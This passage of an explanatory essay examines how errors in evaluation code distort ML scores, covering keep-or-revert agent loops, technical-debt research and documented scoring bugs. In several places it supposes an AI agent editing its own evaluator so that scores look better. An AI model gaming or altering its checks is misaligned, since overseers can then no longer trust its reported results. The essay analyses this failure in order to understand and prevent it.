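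El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often it makes very large errors (the tail of its error distribution). When such errors are common enough, optimising the measure further can stop helping the true goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harm it, which they call the strong form. The evaluator that prints 100 produces the weak form. It would produce the strong form if whatever broke it also damaged the model, for example if a change made the model crash on difficult emails and the evaluator skipped every email that caused a crash.

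David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law makes a similar distinction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes their "regressional" kind as an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, as with the 100 ordinary candidates. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held, as with the broken evaluator. *Embedded Agency* considers the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since Bayesian shrinkage deals with it, and the extremal kind harder to anticipate. The other two kinds are "causal", where changing the measure doesn't change the goal because one doesn't cause the other, and "adversarial", where somebody games the measure.

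### Loops that keep whatever scores better

A keep-or-revert loop makes a change, runs the evaluation, and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Each attempt starts from the best-scoring version so far, so a faulty score can also affect later decisions, whereas in a search over a fixed list it spoils only one.

A well-known example is *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model overnight. A person writes instructions in `program.md`, and the agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model and the training code. The agent is not supposed to edit `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation function. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 experiments in a night.

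The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw the project as little more than AutoML, the automated search over models and settings that large companies have used for years. If they are right, the arithmetic of the 100 candidates applies to both the project and AutoML.

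Karpathy's design separates the agent's work from the evaluator, which is a real safeguard, but it relies on the agent following an instruction. According to the reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch*, `train.py` calls the evaluation function and prints the result, and nothing technically prevents the agent from changing either step. The notes also conclude that the instruction was enough for this set-up.

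Even with a sound evaluator, such a loop keeps some changes by luck. The website Garry's List reproduces a chart of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. One raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training (a "warmup"), and another switched the random seed from 42 to 137. Neither helped in a later session. A new seed only changes the random numbers used in training, so it could hardly have been a better way to train models.

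Hu and Tang explain why a loop that keeps any change with a better score is prone to keeping harmful ones. Suppose a change makes the model worse by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. It will still look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the score overstates the change's effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the loop records a harmful change as a gain of about half a standard deviation. In their experiments, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the loops had many harmful changes that they could mistakenly keep.

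### How one error becomes the baseline

Suppose the evaluator in *autoresearch* were editable, and the agent changed it in the second experiment to count 5 percent too many bytes. From then on, every score would be its true value divided by 1.05. The figures below are invented, and lower scores are better.

| Experiment | True value | Reported value | Score to beat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
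| Starting point | 0.998 | 0.998 | none | keep |
| 1. Better training settings | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.998 | keep |
| 2. Evaluator miscounts bytes | 0.994 | 0.947 | 0.994 | keep |
| 3. Honest improvement, evaluator still wrong | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.947 | keep |
| 3. Same improvement, evaluator repaired | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.947 | revert |

The second experiment doesn't improve the model but produces by far the largest score improvement of the night. If the faulty evaluator stays in place, later scores and the baseline are too low by the same factor, so the error cancels and the loop continues to accept genuine improvements. If somebody repairs the evaluator but leaves 0.947 in the log as the score to beat, the loop rejects every genuine improvement until the true score falls below 0.947. That would take an improvement of 0.047, whereas one actual overnight session of *autoresearch* gained 0.028 in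 total.

So repairing a bug can stop a loop from learning, unless whoever repairs it also rescores the baseline. The loop can also stop learning without any repair if the error affected only the winning run, for example because half the test file was missing during that run.

A faulty edit can also introduce a harmful change. If experiment 2 had worsened the true value from 0.994 to 1.010 while miscounting the bytes, it would have scored 0.962, and the loop would have kept it. Once somebody had repaired the evaluator, undoing the harmful change would score 0.994 and fail to beat 0.962. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which describes a similar loop, notes that the keep-or-revert rule forces the agent into greedy hill-climbing, where every accepted step must improve the score. Such a loop cannot replace a false best score in its log with a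 correct but worse one.

Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, call the general danger a "KEEP ratchet". Their system proposes and tests changes to the recommendations in a gaming app run by the Chinese company NetEase. They audited 1,586 completed evaluations and found that a single run above a fixed threshold could replace the baseline, without a second run to confirm it. They replayed the history with a threshold of 0.001, slightly smaller than the spread of the middle half of all the measured changes, about 0.0012. That spread includes real differences between candidates as well as noise, and they couldn't tell how many of the accepted changes were false. Some of the progress was probably real, because engineers selected changes for nine launches that showed gains in live tests against a control group.

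It is also uncertain whether an inflated baseline does much harm in practice. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with "lock-in", their term for the blocking of later changes. With 16 test items, the measured gains of changes that had to beat an already selected version were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that their model predicted for fresh test items. An inflated baseline would produce this smaller overstatement, because each new change has to score higher to beat it. But it would also keep out some harmful changes, and drawing new test items each round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

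Stricter rules for accepting changes have had mixed results too. *PACE* (2026) reports that 30 to 100 percent of the changes kept by a greedy loop were false improvements, and that a statistical test eliminated both these and the loss of quality they caused. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs didn't reproduce the loss, and none of the three stricter rules tested beat simply keeping the best score. A stricter rule rejects more false improvements, but it also rejects real ones that are too small to prove.

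### A more exact precondition

To choose between two candidates, the company needs the difference between their errors, B₁ − B₂, to be small compared with the difference between their qualities, Q₁ − Q₂. The company can learn from a score even when B isn't 0, because an error that both candidates share can be any size as long as neither score reaches the ceiling.

This condition becomes harder to meet as a project matures. Early on, when candidates differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points are tolerable because 80 percent of the winner's lead is real. A year later, the easy improvements are gone and the standard deviation among candidates is only 0.25 points. Only 20 percent of the winner's lead is then real, even though the evaluator is no worse.

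The score's error must also not depend on the choices the score guides. If the error depends on whether a model uses full stops, contains a leaky lookup table or comes with an edited evaluator, a search that tries enough options will tend to find the ones with errors that most improve their scores. An AI agent that can edit its evaluator has such an option in every experiment.

Some decisions require B itself to be small. For example, if the managers have agreed to launch the model only when it routes 85 percent of emails correctly, they have no second score to subtract.

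## What does the "hidden technical debt" paper argue, and how far does it support the worry?

How large B gets depends partly on how well engineers maintain the pipeline. The best-known account of why this is hard is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by ten engineers at Google (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They argued that teams can build a machine learning system quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining it is difficult and expensive. Atinafu and Cohen cite this paper for their claim that success in machine learning often depends on a measurement channel.

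The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut to finish sooner is borrowing time. The interest is the extra work whenever somebody has to deal with the messy code, and cleaning up the code repays the loan. Sculley and colleagues think that borrowing is often sensible, but they worry about hidden debt, which grows without anyone noticing.

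### Why the debt is hidden

Programmers normally divide software into modules with strict boundaries, so that changing one module doesn't disturb the others. Machine learning weakens these boundaries because a model's behavior depends on data as well as code. Suppose the email model uses both the sender's address and the words of the message. If the company starts recording addresses differently, retraining may also change how much weight the model gives to the words. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to settings, sampling methods and the choice of data too. They locate the debt in the system rather than in the code because somebody who reviews only the edited line won't see these effects.

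As a consequence, improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on each email, and each is wrong on a different 10 emails out of 100. The majority is then always right. If an engineer improves one model so that it is wrong on only 5 emails, all of which a second model also gets wrong, the majority's accuracy falls from 100 to 95 percent.

Much of the debt is in code that does no learning. "Glue code" moves data into and out of general-purpose packages, and Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent glue code. In data preparation, glue code can grow into what they call a "pipeline jungle" as engineers add data sources one by one, until nobody can easily follow the joins, sampling steps and intermediate files.

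Configuration is another source of debt. A large system has settings for which features (model inputs) to use, how to select data, and how to verify results. In a mature system these settings can take up more lines than the code, yet engineers often treat them as an afterthought. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a feature that a system logged incorrectly for a few days in September. Anyone who later trains on that month's data has to know about the error.

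"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also warns about "undeclared consumers". A model writes its predictions to a file or log, and another team's program starts reading them without the model's owners knowing. Even an improvement to the model can then break that program.

### What the authors wrote about measurement

Most of these warnings are about features and predictions, but several apply to a metric with little change. The clearest is the "plain-old-data" smell (a "smell" is a sign of possible trouble). Sculley and colleagues object to storing rich information as bare numbers. They write that in a robust system, a prediction would carry information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used. The bare 0.889 in the email company's metrics file has the same defect.

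A metrics file can have undeclared consumers too. Suppose the customer service manager has a spreadsheet that reads the email model's accuracy each week and calculates how many people are needed to redirect misrouted emails. If an engineer switches the evaluator to top-two accuracy, the figure rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and the spreadsheet cuts the planned staff by almost two thirds. This happens even if the engineer labels the new metric correctly in the report, because the spreadsheet reads only the number.

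"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends monitoring live systems by comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often that label occurs. It notes that a model can pass this "prediction bias" check by predicting average frequencies without looking at its inputs. Suppose that, at the company where 80 percent of emails concern billing, the other nine departments share the rest equally. A program that picks departments at random in those proportions passes the check but routes only about 64 percent of emails correctly (0.8² + 9 × 0.022²). The program that always answers "billing" is correct 80 percent of the time but fails the check because it predicts billing too often.

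The check is still useful because it doesn't depend on the scoring code. It would have exposed the full-stop bug at the first company by showing 50 predictions under "Billing.", a department that doesn't exist.

The paper ends with questions for judging how much debt a system has, and one is how precisely a team can measure the impact of a new change. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing reporting error, but a precise measurement can still be wrong. The leaky lookup table in the email pipeline would appear to add 15 points no matter how many times the team repeated the comparison.

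Sculley and colleagues generally treat evaluation as a solution rather than a source of problems. They recommend finding useless features by removing each one and re-evaluating the model. In the email pipeline, this routine would keep the leaky table, because removing it lowers the score. They also mention using held-out data to set decision thresholds, such as how suspicious an email must look before a filter marks it as spam. They don't discuss how to check the evaluator.

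### A report of experience

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" contains no experiment, no sample of systems and no count of faults. Its figure of 5 percent is a rough illustration, introduced with "might". Its most dramatic incident comes from outside Google. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The paper also acknowledges that there is no strict metric for tracking technical debt over time, and that a team's speed isn't evidence of low debt.

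Experienced engineers are well placed to report what kinds of things go wrong, so the paper is decent evidence that these problems exist. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are or whether they are worse in machine learning than in other software.

### The 2026 citation

Atinafu and Cohen's sentence claims that a measurement channel often determines what counts as success, that the channel is often a single number, and that local evaluation code produces it. Sculley and colleagues don't argue for any of these claims. Their subject is the cost of maintenance, not people or programs that edit an evaluator to raise a score, and they don't use the phrase "measurement channel". Where they discuss metrics, they suggest calculating them separately for different slices of the data, which is the opposite of relying on one number. The nearest support is their remark that teams should reward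 simplicity, reproducibility and stability as much as improvements in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy usually gets more credit.

The sentence may still be true. It describes Atinafu and Cohen's own three test tasks, as well as *autoresearch*. The citation is reasonable as general background on how messy machine learning pipelines are, but a reader who follows it looking for evidence of unreliable scoring code won't find any. The two papers by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards are a closer source, and Atinafu and Cohen cite them later in their own paper, where they describe metrics as "potentially corruptible channels".

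Other researchers have also read more into the 2015 paper than it contains. In *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies for signs of "algorithm debt", which arises when developers implement algorithms in ways that limit a system's scalability or degrade its model. They quote Sculley and colleagues as saying that "mis-calibrated inputs lead to model degradation", but those words aren't in the 2015 paper. Sculley and colleagues warn that correcting a mis-calibrated input may change the behavior of a model that has adapted to the error. This is close to what happened in the keep-or-revert loop, where repairing the evaluator left a baseline that the loop couldn't beat.

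The survey adds little to the case against metrics. Only seven of the 42 studies mention algorithm debt by name, and the survey team inferred it in the other 35. Their database search also required the phrase "Hidden Technical Debt", so it favored research that builds on the 2015 paper. They include plain old data among their nine smells but treat it mainly as a source of inefficiency, as when a program receives an image as raw bytes and has to do extra work to interpret it. A metric without a record of its origin is a different problem, because the reader may not realise anything is missing.

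The worry about metrics follows from the 2015 paper only with several added premises: faults are common in these pipelines, evaluation code has them too, they can change a score without anyone noticing, and choosing models by their scores favors the faults that raise scores.

### Are faults common?

Sculley and four other Google engineers, including Breck and Cai, turned the warnings into a checklist in 2017. Their paper, *The ML Test Score*, lists 28 tests, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 6, 6, 6 and 1 scores 1. The engineers wanted teams to treat all four areas as essential.

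"The ML Test Score" reports interviews with 36 teams across Google, which found that no test was in use at more than 80 percent of them. One team discovered in the process that a thousand-line file that created its model's features had no tests. One of the least used tests, which the paper considers perhaps the most important, checks that the system calculates features the same way in live use as in training. The paper attributes production problems at many teams to mismatches of this kind. These interviews are better evidence than the 2015 paper because they cover a stated number of teams with a common set of questions. But they come from one company, and they mostly measure missing tests rather than faults.

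Other researchers have counted "self-admitted" technical debt, meaning comments in which programmers acknowledge a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 others and found about twice as much self-admitted debt in the machine learning projects. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each type and added 159 projects built around large language models. They found a much smaller gap, with such comments making up 4.10 percent of all comments in machine learning projects, 3.95 percent in language model projects and 3.23 percent in other software.

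Even these figures are unreliable, because an automatic classifier picked out the comments. When Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the comments it picked from the language model projects, they judged 44 percent to be false positives. Comments are also a poor test of the original argument, because if the debt arises from interactions between parts of a system, programmers may not know about it and so can't admit to it.

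This body of work makes it likely that machine learning pipelines contain a lot of untested and provisional code. It doesn't show that they are far worse than other software, but the worry about metrics doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Does evaluation code have its share?

The debt studies have found relatively little debt in the evaluator, even though one would expect it to have ordinary bugs, since it is ordinary code and reads data prepared in the same way as the training data.

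Selvanayagam and colleagues sorted the admitted shortcuts by stage of development. Deployment and monitoring had 30 percent, initial model training had 23 percent, and evaluation had only 8 percent, which is probably a dozen or so comments because the classified sample was small. The researchers suggest that evaluation has little debt partly because programmers can modify its scripts independently of the rest of the system, and conclude that teams can change these scripts quickly with minimal technical risk.

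This is sensible advice about maintenance, but the same property creates a risk for measurement. If nothing else depends on `evaluate.py`, an edit that skips awkward rows won't cause a crash elsewhere, and the only visible effect will be a better score. The count also includes only shortcuts that programmers recognised, so it misses the bugs nobody has noticed, which are the most misleading ones in an evaluator.

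Early shortcuts in an evaluator may last. In the language model projects, programmers eventually removed 49.1 percent of all admitted shortcuts, but only 4.2 percent of those introduced first in their file. The figures cover all kinds of code, so they may not hold for evaluation scripts, which are easier to replace.

Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, combined typical coding tasks with three types of fault (missing, incomplete and wrong) to produce 34 candidate issues. Nine practitioners discussed and rated these in two online sessions of about two hours each. The researchers kept an issue if the median participant at least partially agreed that it could occur in practice and contribute to debt. Thirty issues passed, and the median participant fully agreed that 24 of these were relevant.

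Three of those 24 bear directly on measurement: failing to split the data into training and test sets, splitting it wrongly, and choosing an incomplete set of evaluation metrics. But the practitioners rejected only four candidates, and two of these were choosing the wrong metric and using evaluation methods wrongly.

The participants were experienced practitioners, so they probably recognized that these mistakes were harmful but didn't consider them debt. When they discussed another rejected candidate, failing to read in the data at all, one participant said that "it would be a bug". Debt normally means a shortcut that works for now but creates extra work later, whereas a wrong score is a fault from the start. The study had only nine participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts, so the ratings can't confirm this explanation. They do suggest that studies of technical debt may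 leave out evaluator bugs by definition.

Breck and colleagues left a similar gap, since none of their 28 tests checks the code that calculates the metric. One test checks whether the metric used in development predicts the effect on real users, and they suggest doing this by giving a small group of users a deliberately worsened model. This would expose an evaluator that always prints 0.97, because the score wouldn't fall with the model's quality. But an evaluator that adds 0.05 to every score would pass, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. They deliberately left out general good practice such as unit tests, which check small pieces of code on known inputs. A unit test for `evaluate.py` could catch both faults.

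Evaluation code plausibly has faults, as other code does, but research on technical debt has barely tested this. Direct studies of scoring bugs are much better evidence.

### Would anyone notice?

Breck and colleagues warn that a bug in the code that creates features may be almost impossible to detect once it affects both the training and test data. Suppose a script in the email pipeline accidentally cuts every stored email to its first 200 characters. The model trains on shortened emails and does well on shortened test emails. The evaluator counts correctly, but the score doesn't measure how well the model handles the full emails it receives in live use.

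A participant in the study by Ximenes and colleagues described a team that had meant to compare models built from the same data, but the dataset versions got mixed up. The result was very poor, but the cause "wasn't immediately obvious because the model was working". The low score prompted somebody to look for an explanation. If the mix-up had produced a slightly higher score than expected, the team might well have accepted it.

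Atinafu and Cohen's own data are more relevant here than their citation. They ran 240 control episodes in which the agent edited nothing and neither the evaluator nor the test data was protected. The reported score differed from the reference metric in 11 of them. In another 240, which left the evaluator open but kept the training script away from the test data, the two never differed. Atinafu and Cohen classify the 11 mismatches as inconclusive and mention noise and small differences between copies of the data as possible causes. Nobody would have noticed the mismatches without a second calculation.

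### From faulty to favorable

The worry is that people and programs searching for higher scores will tend to end up with errors in their favor. Sculley and colleagues don't discuss this. They observe that engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient, but their point concerns undeclared consumers, not inflated scores. Support for the worry comes from work on corrupted rewards and from the arithmetic of picking the best of a hundred candidates, which tends to select favorable errors even when everyone is honest.

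However, the CACE principle does strengthen the argument in one way the paper doesn't mention. If changing anything changes everything, a new training setting might also make the model write "Billing." instead of "Billing", or give more of the rambling answers that the evaluator skips. The evaluator's error would then no longer cancel out when the company compares the old model with the new one, even though nobody had touched `evaluate.py`.

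## How much can honest mistakes in evaluation code change the number?

Honest mistakes in scoring have changed accuracy figures by more than 30 percentage points on the same model outputs. Smaller mistakes can still change a score by more than the improvements that researchers publish.

The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same outputs twice. When two versions of an evaluator score the same saved answers, model quality (Q) and the luck of which questions were in the test (e) stay the same. In R = Q + B + e, only B can differ, so the whole difference between the two scores is reporting error. If the prompt or an agent's tools change, the model writes new answers that may really be better or worse, so the difference between the scores mixes model quality with reporting quality.

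### A dollar sign worth 33 points

Compressed models store their internal numbers less precisely to save memory, and developers often claim these models perform as well as the originals. While auditing such claims, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small uncompressed language model, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with numerical answers.

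The model explains its reasoning before it answers, so the evaluator has to find the answer in the text. The harness runs two filters on the same outputs to do this. The strict filter matches four hash marks followed by a number, as in "#### 18". The flexible filter also accepts other formats. The model often wrote "#### $18", which the strict filter doesn't match because of the dollar sign.

The strict filter found no valid answer in 617 of the 1,000 responses and marked them all wrong. Singh's own answer-reading code judged 336 of those 617 to be correct. The two scores were

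strict filter: 232 / 1,000 = 0.232

flexible filter: 566 / 1,000 = 0.566

The flexible filter counted 334 more correct answers, which almost exactly matches the 336 that the strict filter had thrown away.

An engineer who noticed the 617 unreadable responses might skip them, like the engineer who skipped the awkward emails while fixing a crash. That would leave 232 correct answers out of 383, or 0.606, a third score from the same model outputs.

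If the score is meant to measure whether the model can solve the problems, 0.566 is probably close to the truth, and the strict filter has a reporting error of about −0.33. The flexible filter may also make mistakes, such as picking up a number the model didn't mean as its answer. The strict score would be better if the answers had to go straight into a program that can't read dollar signs. But someone who sees only "GSM8K: 0.232" can't tell that formatting was part of the test.

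This error doesn't cancel out when we compare models. Suppose another model solves 400 of the problems and never writes a dollar sign. It scores 0.400 with either filter, which is 17 points above Qwen under the strict filter and 17 points below it under the flexible one.

Singh repeated the comparison on 200 problems, with a plan fixed in advance. The model scored 0.575 with the flexible filter and 0.120 with the strict one. Switching to the strict filter changed the marks on 91 problems (45.5 percent), all from right to wrong. Replacing the model with a compressed version changed the marks on 28.7 percent of the same problems on average, so the choice of filter affected more marks than the compression being audited. Singh calls the study exploratory, and it covers one small model, so other models may lose much less to the strict filter.

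### More scores that changed while the outputs didn't

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how the software around a language model affects its scores on safety tests. A side experiment used multiple-choice questions to compare several frameworks for building AI agents. When the scoring code couldn't find an answer in the expected format, it looked for a standalone capital letter. If a response began "I can determine that...", the code took the pronoun "I" as the answer.

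The bug affected some frameworks far more than others. Responses averaged 765 characters with OpenAI's Agents SDK but one character with CrewAI, and a single letter is easy to read correctly. The bug introduced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points and produced an apparent gap of 48 points between these two frameworks. When Gringras restricted the code to the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points, and formatting still accounted for the remaining gap. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, after a check that repeated the statistical analysis under many different choices had missed it.

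The main study's scorer avoided this bug by accepting only letters that were options for the question, but the study had a similar problem. Most models wrote "Answer: (A)", whereas Llama 4 reasoned at length and could mention several options before answering. Taking the last valid answer instead of the first raised Llama 4's accuracy on a test of social bias from 76.7 to 93.0 percent and made no material difference to the other models.

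The way unreadable answers are scored can change the direction of a result. Gemini 3 Pro appeared 1.6 points less safe in a tool-using set-up than without it when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer when Gringras left them out. Either rule is defensible, so this is more a choice than a mistake, but readers need to know which rule was used.

An earlier version of the same paper made a more serious mistake by using keywords to detect when a model refused a request. Gringras later had a language model judge the responses instead. The comparison showed that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the estimated rate at which intermediate steps leaked information fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent with the language model judge. The judge may be wrong too, but a second judge agreed with it about refusals on roughly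 95 percent of a large sample.

Sometimes two teams use the same name for different metrics. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) audited the use of a benchmark in which models work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of its fragments' masses. A prediction counts as correct if its InChIKey, a text code for the molecule, matches the true one. The first 14 characters describe which atoms are connected, and the full 27 also describe how the atoms are arranged in space, which a spectrum often can't reveal.

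The model FRIGID got 9.05 percent right by the short code and 4.97 percent by the full one. A simpler version, FRIGID-base, got 8.21 percent by the short code. A table that used the full code for FRIGID and the short code for FRIGID-base would put them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistent metric settings are enough to reorder the leaderboard even when every prediction stays the same. One paper on their leaderboard did use the full code in its main text, and they had to take the comparable figure from its appendix. However, after they corrected all the errors they found in this task, the ranking of the methods didn't change much.

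Liu and colleagues also reported a problem in the evaluation code of Khoo and Barzilay, who had argued that looking up the most similar known spectrum outperforms machine learning. The code left out every test spectrum for which the lookup found no training example with the same chemical formula. It therefore evaluated the lookup on only 6,571 of 16,042 test spectra (41 percent), while the machine learning model it was said to beat was tested on a harder set. Some of Liu's team develop competing models and so have a stake in the result, but the team released its analysis and code. Khoo later added a fallback so that every spectrum received a prediction.

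Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a bug in a 3,700-line harness they built in Python and Go to compare AI agents on machine learning research tasks. A default value in one language hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Automated tests and looking at the outputs both missed the bug, and they found it only by searching the database.

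Gilda and Gilda don't report how far the scores were off. When a bug counts failed scripts as successes, the error equals the failure rate. If 10 percent of one agent's scripts fail and 40 percent of another's do, both appear to succeed every time, so the bug inflates the first agent's success rate by 10 percentage points and the second's by 40. In the same project, scores kept stopping at 90.5 percent of the best known result, and Gilda and Gilda wrongly suspected the harness. The scores stopped there because the language model kept choosing the same component for its solutions.

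Even correct scores can produce different rankings, depending on how someone summarises them. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models using their published results on ten tests from HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard. They ranked the models both by average score and by lowest score, and the two top fives had no model in common.

### What BLEU taught machine translation

Translation researchers encountered this problem years before language models became popular. Their standard metric, BLEU, scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation. The score depends on how the evaluator splits the text into words. "Rich-text" can count as one word or two, and punctuation can be split from the word before it or left attached.

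In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations under several common schemes. The German-to-English translations got 31.2 with a popular word-splitting tool, 31.7 when compound words were also split, and 33.0 with the official script of the field's annual competition. This 1.8-point range was the widest among twelve language directions, and the average range was about 1 point. Ignoring capital letters raised the 33.0 to 34.2. Post notes that such differences are often much larger than the gains papers report for a new method.

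The settings were also hard to find out afterwards. Post looked at seven influential papers and couldn't clearly determine the scheme in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Post had made the same kind of mistake in an early personal workflow, which altered the reference translations and shifted scores by half a point.

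Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations and applies its own word-splitting, so users have no reason to touch either. It also prints a signature, a short line of text that records the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capital letters, the word-splitting scheme and the program's version. Two scores with the same signature are comparable. The test set needs recording because one popular English-to-German set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004.

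Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 machine translation papers in 2021 and concluded that standardised scoring tools were still far from widespread. They also found that in recent papers, researchers tended to copy scores from earlier work without checking that the scores were comparable.

### A judge that hardly noticed broken code

A measurement channel can also fail by leaving the score unchanged when the model gets worse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a Qwen model on 421 programming problems. The versions were the original model, one trained further with rewards for passing tests, and one trained further with rewards for a language model's approval.

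In the first evaluation, about 0.4 percent of each version's answers were not valid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers, the original model's rate stayed the same, but the rates for the two trained versions rose to 63 and 67 percent. Nearly all the invalid answers from the version trained on approval had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, which prevents Python from running any of the program.

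A larger Qwen model judged the answers by reading them, without running them. The metric was Pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. For the version trained on approval, Pass@32 fell only from 96.67 to 93.95 percent. B grew because Q fell while R barely fell.

The judge was partly responsible because it approved 61 percent of the damaged model's invalid answers, compared with 83 percent of its valid ones. These rates imply that it approved about 68 percent of the model's answers overall. The metric increased the effect because almost every problem received at least one approval over dozens of attempts. The judge put the damaged model 16 points behind the original with one attempt per problem, but only 0.7 points behind with 128.

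The table compares four checks on the new answers. The last three columns show the percentage of problems with at least one success in 128 attempts.

| Version | Valid Python (% of answers) | Judge approves | Judge approves and code is valid | Code passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60 | 97.15 | 97.15 | 44.18 |
| Trained on tests | 36.96 | 95.25 | 66.27 | 30.17 |
| Trained on approval | 33.10 | 96.44 | 66.51 | 28.27 |

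Fetanat couldn't determine what had damaged the trained models, because the records of the original files and settings were incomplete. The two damaged versions came from the same release process, so they are closer to one incident than two. The judge also scored the two evaluations separately and may have changed slightly between them.

In a controlled test that avoids the uncertainty about the cause, Fetanat added an extra bracket to roughly 10 to 60 percent of the original model's answers and had the judge rescore them. Pass@32 changed by at most 0.24 points. A syntax check would have caught the damage without any tests and without running the program.

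### When the set-up changes what the model does

The 44.18 percent in the table's last column is itself misleadingly low. Most of the 421 problems come from a set called MBPP, whose tests call a function by a particular name. The prompts didn't give that name, so a correct program could fail because its function had a different one. When Fetanat added the names and generated new answers, the original model's Pass@128 on these problems rose from 12.45 to 79.38 percent.

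Some of this 67-point rise is reporting error, because the old tests rejected good programs that used the wrong function name. But the name may also have helped the model understand the task, in which case the new programs were better. Renaming the functions in the old answers and rerunning the tests would separate the two effects.

In the side experiment with agent frameworks, Gringras found that the code left the answer options out of the prompts for the social bias test, so the models couldn't choose "unknown", which is often the unbiased answer. Every model chose it 0 percent of the time, which at first looked like strong evidence that the frameworks made models more biased.

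Ordinary settings can have similar effects. Singh kept the same small Qwen model and flexible filter and changed only how the harness presented the questions. A chat template formats a prompt as turns in a conversation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test and change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that became wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (200 problems): worked examples as separate turns | 0.575 | 0.515 | 30 / 18 |
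| GSM8K: no chat template | 0.575 | 0.475 | 42 / 22 |
| GSM8K: all the harness's defaults | 0.575 | 0.495 | 38 / 22 |
| MMLU (400 questions): no chat template | 0.415 | 0.460 | 33 / 51 |

The harness made the change in the first row automatically whenever the chat template was on. With so few questions, chance could explain that 6-point drop, and the other differences are uncertain too. But removing the template lowered the score on one test and raised it on the other, so no single correction would make the two set-ups comparable. A small difference in score can also hide many changed answers. In the first row, the last column shows that 48 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong, although the number of correct answers fell by only 12.

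A bug in the code that runs a model can have a much larger effect. Programs often process several inputs together in a batch and pad the shorter ones with blanks, which the model should ignore. Liu and colleagues found that the published code for MIST, a widely reused component that interprets mass spectra, didn't exclude these blanks. With an old version of MIST, a system for identifying molecules got 10.73 percent right when it processed spectra one at a time and 31.75 percent when it processed them in batches of 24. With a freshly trained replacement, the system got 3.29 percent. The bug may not be the whole explanation, because the old version's predictions also looked as if test data had leaked into its training, and nobody could reproduce that version from the published instructions. Researchers had already built several later systems on it.

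An AI agent's harness can matter as much as the choice of model. The harness is the program that controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it can use, and when it retries or stops. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents fix problems in real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

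The model produced different code under each harness, so the 9.5-point difference isn't purely a reporting difference. A harness that runs the tests and shows the model what failed gives it a chance to correct its work. If the scoring was sound, B was zero both times, and a team that switched from SEAL to Claude Code could expect more working fixes on tasks like these. Each score describes a combination of model and harness, so it is misreporting to attribute 55.4 percent to the model alone and compare it with another model's score from a different harness.

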